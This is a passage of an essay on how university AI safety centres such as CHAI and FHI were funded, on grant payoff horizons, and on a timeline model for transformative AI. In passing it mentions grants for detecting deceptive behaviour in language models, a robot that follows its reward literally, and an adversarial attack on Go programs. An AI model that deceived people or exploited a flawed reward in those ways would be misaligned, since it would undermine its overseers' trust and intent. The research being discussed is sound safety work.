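CHAI's indirect influence would be harder to find, but someone could compare Berkeley with similar universities that had no centre, using only the years before ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety rose from 1% to 5% of machine learning papers at Berkeley between 2015 and 2022, and from 1% to 3% at the others. The centre would account for at most the extra two percentage points, and perhaps less, because Russell would have attracted some of those students anyway. The comparison would also miss anyone at another university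 who took up the subject after a CHAI workshop. Finding those people would require checking attendance lists and internships against the names on early safety papers.

Without such a study, the centres can at best claim credit for part of the change in opinion between 2016 and 2022, and even this is doubtful. CHAI had only a handful of students in its first years, and researchers at Google and OpenAI had already helped make the subject respectable with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read paper that came out two months before CHAI's grant.

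### Whether universities still matter

Some people who accept all this would still spend new money elsewhere. The newest AI models cost far more to train than any university can afford, and outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to show them. Strauss and colleagues list what companies withhold, including records of how people use a model, reports of safety failures and the data used to adjust its behaviour. An academic who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice has to test it from outside or wait for newspapers to report an incident. Companies also pay much better, so a university may train a researcher for five years and lose them to a company within months.

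Academic publishing is also slow. O'Donovan and colleagues closed their survey in July 2024 and released the paper in March 2026. By then, the AI systems their respondents had in mind were long out of date.

Company papers are already much more influential than university papers. In Strauss's sample, which covers all research on generative AI, the six universities produced 3,578 papers with an average of 22 citations, and the five companies produced 1,527 with an average of 78. Citations partly measure fame, since a paper on a popular product will be cited often regardless of its quality. But the difference is large enough to matter to a funder who wants other researchers to notice safety work.

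The first argument for universities is their independence. A company has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. In the sample, for example, universities wrote 53 papers on misinformation and companies wrote eight, though universities wrote little more than twice as many papers overall. Governor Kathy Hochul gave the same reason for New York's centre, saying that the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word".

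This argument is sound but easy to overstate. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on misinformation, medicine, finance and other high-risk areas, and found that these made up only 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the companies' papers. Academics were free to study these areas but mostly didn't, perhaps because they lacked the data. Professors also take company money, and a laboratory that relies on Nvidia for its computing may be freer to criticise OpenAI than to suggest that the world should buy fewer chips. Universities are no longer the only independent testers either. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models from OpenAI and other developers before release, which few academics can do.

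Strauss and colleagues suggest giving approved academics limited samples of companies' data, with personal details protected. Accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would need some protection from lawsuits. If New York arranged something like this for its 80 scientists, much of the case against universities would no longer apply, at least for research on how people use AI. The state's new law is a first step, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

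Companies and non-profits can run fellowships, but they depend on universities for people with doctorates, and a professor who stays for thirty years may supervise dozens. Universities can also do theoretical work that needs little computing. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved their result about the off switch with a few lines of algebra, and New York's centre plans to study the mathematical limits of AI and ways to verify that a system behaves as intended. Companies may well neglect such work because it has little immediate commercial value.

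Universities are poorly suited to testing the latest AI models, but they are still a good place to train the people who will test later ones. Whether they can also hold companies to account depends on access that most do not yet have.

### How funders now divide their money

A Coefficient Giving staff member writes in an EA Forum discussion, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the organisation expects to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026. That is roughly fifty times the total of its listed grants for CHAI. Coefficient Giving does not appear to publish how its AI funding is split between universities and independent groups, but its current way of making grants offers some clues.

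The foundation closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its staff could look for projects and people themselves. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers, mentions founding new organisations as part of the job. Founding a charity is much easier than founding a university department, so this approach probably favours independent groups.

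Academics can still apply for grants. Coefficient Giving's call for work on AI governance, *Request for Proposals*, was open to universities, non-profits and companies, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. CHAI, by contrast, received two five-year grants. A professor relying on two-year grants would need to win three in a row to support one American doctoral student until graduation.

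Other money goes to individual professors. In 2026, Ohio State held a session for its academics on Coefficient Giving and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The university's *Event Recap* lists Schmidt awards of $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Three Ohio State researchers had already won $500,000 from Schmidt for work on AI safety. Grants like these spread the subject to universities that have no famous centre, and they don't depend on an institute that a faculty could close. But they don't pay for the workshops, internships and engineers that were CHAI's most distinctive contribution.

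Several smaller funders bypass institutions. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes one fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Another, Manifund, can make a grant in days, whereas FHI once needed 308 emails to collect a grant.

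## How many years the grants needed to pay off

A grant's payoff horizon is the time between the payment and the benefit that justified it. Some benefits of a university centre take much longer than others. A famous director can attract attention on the day the centre opens, but a student who joins a year later will need about five years to finish a doctorate, and at least as long again to supervise a student of their own to completion.

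| Benefit | Delay | Date for a 2016 grant |
|---|---|---|
| A known name | None | 2016 |
| Papers | One to three years | 2017–2019 |
| First doctorates | About six years | 2022 |
| Doctorates for the graduates' own students | About twelve years | 2028 |

The six years are made up of a wait of up to a year for the next group of applicants and about five years of study. The twelve-year figure is based on a graduate becoming a professor almost at once and taking on a student straight away. Many graduates spend a few years as postdocs first, and many never become professors, so 2028 is an early date.

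### The dates at CHAI and FHI

CHAI's reputation attracted people more gradually than the table suggests. Its annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, according to Russell's 2020 progress report. By then the professors who select doctoral students for Berkeley's AI laboratory had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI, though several of those professors belonged to the centre and so were not neutral observers. In autumn 2020 a record six new students joined CHAI.

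Papers came soon after the grant. *Inverse Reward Design*, published in 2017 by Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a final instruction. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a garden quickly and tests it only on grass. A robot that follows the reward literally might drive straight through a pond, whereas one that treats it as evidence would allow for the fact that the designer never considered ponds, and go round. The papers came quickly partly because the group was already working on such problems before the grant.

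Russell's own writing took a little longer. *Human Compatible* appeared in 2019. The fourth edition of his textbook, which covers the dangers of giving machines fixed objectives, followed in 2020. Almost 1,500 universities use the textbook, so it may reach more future researchers than anything else he has done. But an undergraduate who read it in 2020 probably wouldn't finish a doctorate before the late 2020s.

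The six-year estimate for doctorates is accurate. CHAI's website lists starting and finishing years for 13 former doctoral students, who took five and a half years on average. Of the five who started after the grant, Smitha Milli and Dan Hendrycks finished in 2022, Adam Gleave in 2023, and Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins in 2024.

Some of the graduates' students have finished their doctorates, but only because their supervisors started before CHAI existed. Dorsa Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, and her student Erdem Bıyık completed his at Stanford in 2022. Hadfield-Menell began in 2013. His student Stephen Casper received a doctorate from MIT in 2026, according to Shapira (2026), and is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School. These two cases took ten and thirteen years from the supervisor's first year as a doctoral student, so twelve is a fair estimate. Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic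 Alignment Group at MIT also published a paper on assistance games in 2025, which suggests that CHAI's central idea is spreading to another university as its graduates move there.

The students who started after the grant may not repeat this pattern. None of the five is a professor; three work for companies and two run non-profits. Andrea Bajcsy, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon, may also have started after the grant, but CHAI's website doesn't give her starting year. Unless later students take academic jobs, the grant could lead to very few doctorates in 2028.

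Influential ideas can take much longer to pay off, as FHI's history shows. In 2008, three years after it opened, the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks and published a book of the same name, which Sandberg considers a milestone in creating an academic community. *Superintelligence* came out nine years after the institute opened. In 2007 FHI also held a workshop on whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer). Sandberg writes that when many of the participants met again in 2023, much of what they had once only imagined had become practical.

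Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI had far less time to pay off. The Research Scholars Programme was the quickest form of training, since scholars who arrived in 2018 could finish the two-year programme in 2020. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy also paid for new doctoral places. A student who started that autumn would have finished in 2023 or 2024, about when Oxford closed the institute.

### What Open Philanthropy expected in 2016

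In May 2016, three months before the CHAI grant, Karnofsky wrote that the likelihood of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would lead to an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident it would lead to one of at least 1%.

The 10% is a lower bound. Karnofsky wrote his best guess as ">=10%" and thought it very unlikely to fall below that without a great deal more investigation or new information. He gave no upper limit, so his estimate is also consistent with a figure as high as 40%. He also gave no date by which he thought transformative AI more likely than not.

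Karnofsky's main evidence was long conversations with three friends who were junior AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had tried to list the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not, and the list did not seem especially long. He admitted that three friends were not a representative sample. He gave less weight to surveys because he suspected that people answered them without much thought. In the survey he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034.

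In his post on the philanthropic opportunity, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". Open Philanthropy therefore had to choose grants that made sense whether transformative AI was ten or a hundred years away.

### A simple model

Suppose that each year brings the same chance, *p*, that transformative AI arrives, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is

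(1 − *p*)^*t*.

This is also the chance that a benefit with a delay of *t* years comes in time. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, then (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.9, and *p* is about 0.5% a year. The chance that the first doctorates come in time is 0.9^(6/20), or 97%. The table also shows two faster cases, one with a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and one with a 50% chance within 10.

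| Chance of arrival | Yearly chance | Papers (2 years) | First doctorates (6 years) | Graduates' students (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 20 years | 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 50% within 20 years | 3.4% | 93% | 81% | 66% |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.7% | 87% | 66% | 44% |

At Karnofsky's 10%, delay matters little, and a funder should choose a result in twelve years over one in two years if it is even slightly better. But the 10% was a minimum, so the 97% and 94% are maximums. An exact 10% would also imply even odds only after about 130 years, much later than many people who worried about AI expected. If the odds were even at ten years, the graduates' students would more likely than not come too late.

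The model assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which is unrealistic for a technology that builds on earlier progress. Suppose instead that the risk starts near zero and grows in proportion to the time since the grant. If *m* is the number of years until the odds are even, the chance that a benefit comes in time becomes

0.5^((*t*/*m*)²).

If the risk increases over time, and the odds are even at 20 years, the six-year figure rises from 81% to 94% and the twelve-year figure from 66% to 78%. With even odds at ten years, the six-year figure rises from 66% to 78%, but the twelve-year figure falls from 44% to 37%. A rising risk is lower in the early years and higher in the later ones, so it favours doctorates over a second generation of students.

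The model also counts no benefit until it is complete. Doctoral students do research long before they graduate, so the model understates the value of funding them. But a new graduate may need about three years in a job before having much influence, which would raise the delay from six years to nine. With a constant risk and even odds at ten years, the chance of being in time would then fall from 66% to 54%. The model also assumes that safety research is useless once transformative AI exists. If the change takes several years, as the industrial revolution took decades, people who finish training partway through could still help.

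### Whether the grants assumed decades

Open Philanthropy funded doctoral places, new research groups and an attempt to win over the rest of a discipline. Much of this makes most sense if AI is decades away. Karnofsky called supporting growing fields and institutions "necessarily slow", and said it meant backing groups more for their leadership and mission than for their immediate plans.

CHAI's research needed even longer to pay off. Four years after the grant, Russell reported that the centre was in "only the first phase" of turning its theory into a practical and safe framework. Even if he was right about the theory, he would still have had to persuade other researchers to adopt it, and they would have had to build competitive systems with it. Meanwhile, companies were improving their existing methods every few months.

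Still, Karnofsky did not assume that AI would take decades to arrive. He called a 20-year window "urgent" by the standards of philanthropy, and would have given AI a lower priority if he had thought its chance of arriving in that time was negligible. He also preferred work that would be useful in many different scenarios. But Open Philanthropy did not say, in its public explanations of the grants to CHAI and FHI, which benefits the grants had to produce by what date, or what the centres should do differently if AI advanced quickly.

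There is a good case that the grants would have helped even in a fast scenario, by giving companies and governments trained people early. Rohin Shah joined CHAI in autumn 2017 and had accepted a job at DeepMind by July 2020 (CHAI 2020), more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. While still a student, he started a weekly newsletter on alignment that reached more than 1,700 subscribers. Several junior researchers at FHI worked in government for a time as technology policy advisers.

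Established experts were useful at even shorter notice, when a university had no time to train anyone of similar standing. In the first five months of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, Russell met or addressed officials and legislators from seven countries and the European Union's negotiators, according to the list in his 2023 report.

New students contributed much less to these early benefits. At least nine of CHAI's 18 recorded graduates had finished by the end of 2022, and seven of those nine had started their doctorates in 2016 or earlier. The centre produced results fastest when it persuaded people already partway through their training to change subject. Shah accepted a job at DeepMind about three years after joining CHAI, half the time it takes to recruit and train a new student.

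AI has progressed fast enough to make the long plan risky, but not so fast that the first doctorates came too late. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes two kinds of system that work without human help. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology, and the second could do, at a similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading companies and had solved famous problems in mathematics. But people still directed most research and did most of the world's paid work, so neither condition had clearly been met.

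One obstacle Karnofsky mentioned was unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns from unlabelled data. He thought it could prove very difficult and slow the whole field down. The obstacle has turned out to be much smaller than it might have been, since language models now acquire most of their knowledge in roughly this way, by predicting ordinary text.

The ten years that have passed without transformative AI are only weak evidence that it is still far off. If the chance of its arrival is the same every year, the probability of ten years without it was 95% on the 10% estimate, 71% with even odds of arrival within 20 years, and 50% with even odds within ten. Ten years without it therefore favour the slowest of these cases over the fastest by only about two to one, and the abilities of today's systems are stronger evidence for a faster arrival.

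The students who joined CHAI after the grant graduated at a good time, between 2022 and 2024, when companies and governments were enlarging their safety teams. A funder in 2016 had sound reasons to pay for their training. The case for funding a second generation, taught by CHAI's graduates, is much weaker now than it was in 2016, because AI has advanced quickly and so few of CHAI's newer graduates have become professors.

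### Grants of three and five years

CHAI's first five-year grant ended in August 2021, but the first students it could have attracted did not finish until 2022. Watkins started in autumn 2019, with less than two years of the grant left, and needed nearly five years to finish. Open Philanthropy renewed its support partly to expand student training, but a student who joined in autumn 2021 would typically finish in early 2027, about a year after the second five-year term ended. Berkeley and other funders could cover some of the gap, though a centre that relies on them cannot promise to fund a student's full doctorate from its own grant.

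FHI's three-year award suited its two-year scholarships and was just long enough for a British doctorate that started immediately. It would have been too short for another book on the scale of *Superintelligence* even without the hiring freeze.

An important advantage of short grants is that the funder can change its mind. A ten-year promise in 2016 would have tied Open Philanthropy to research plans the professors made before anyone had built a modern language model. The foundation could have kept most of this freedom by promising each student funding for a whole doctorate and reviewing the rest of the centre's budget every two or three years.

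Open Philanthropy used a similar arrangement in a separate programme. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes about $1 million over five years for four doctoral researchers in 2021, or $50,000 each a year. In 2022 the foundation chose eleven more and expected to spend about $1.84 million on them over five years, or roughly $33,000 each a year. Because it selected individual researchers, their funding depended less on how any one centre fared. The fellowships could not replace a centre's seminars, supervisors and engineers, but they matched the length of a doctorate better than the grants to CHAI and FHI did.

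### What to buy from a university when time is short

Suppose a funder at the end of 2026 thinks there are even odds of transformative AI within five years. If the yearly risk is constant, a benefit that takes two years has a 76% chance of arriving before transformative AI, a new doctorate 44%, and a doctorate later earned by that graduate's own student 19%. For the same money, the new doctorate would have to be worth more than 1.7 times as much as the two-year benefit to be the better purchase, and the student's doctorate more than four times as much. A good doctorate could well meet the first threshold, but a funder would probably struggle to be confident that a student who won't apply for several years would meet the second.

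This funder should start with people who already have most of the training they need. A postdoc who knows how to verify software, or a doctoral student with two years left, could begin useful safety research within months. Paying a university to release an established professor from teaching would be even quicker.

Practical support can also make existing researchers more productive. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing power and hire a part-time administrator for the cluster. It probably made this grant in February 2022, which brings its listed spending on CHAI to about $20.7 million. It later paid for CHAI's interns too. An internship lasts months, so Open Philanthropy soon learns whether an intern is suited to the work.

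Workshops may be the cheapest way to change what experienced researchers do. According to Russell's report, a little over half of the participants in CHAI's 2020 workshop said they had significantly changed their work because of it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people tend to be polite to their hosts and CHAI had chosen the guests from recommendations by past participants. A funder could check more carefully by asking participants what they were working on before the workshop and comparing their answers with the papers they had written two years later.

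Students can also help governments before they graduate. While still at MIT, Casper worked at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute and contributed to the International AI Safety Report, according to SCAI's *Stephen CASPER* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. He also supervised other researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme. A funder could pay for more such placements without waiting for anyone to become a professor, and the students would return to the university knowing more about what governments need.

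Some of the money should still go to new doctoral students, because forecasts of AI's arrival may be wrong and because students contribute before they graduate. Three years before Gleave finished his doctorate, he and several colleagues published an early version of the research that led to the attack on Go programs. They showed that one program could make another fail by behaving almost at random. If AI does advance quickly, students who can design and interpret such tests will be useful before they finish their degrees.

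Endowments and new departments are much harder to justify on a five-year horizon. An endowment that pays out 4% a year leaves four-fifths of the gift unspent after five years. A funder who expects transformative AI within five years should want a university to spend the money while it can still make a difference.
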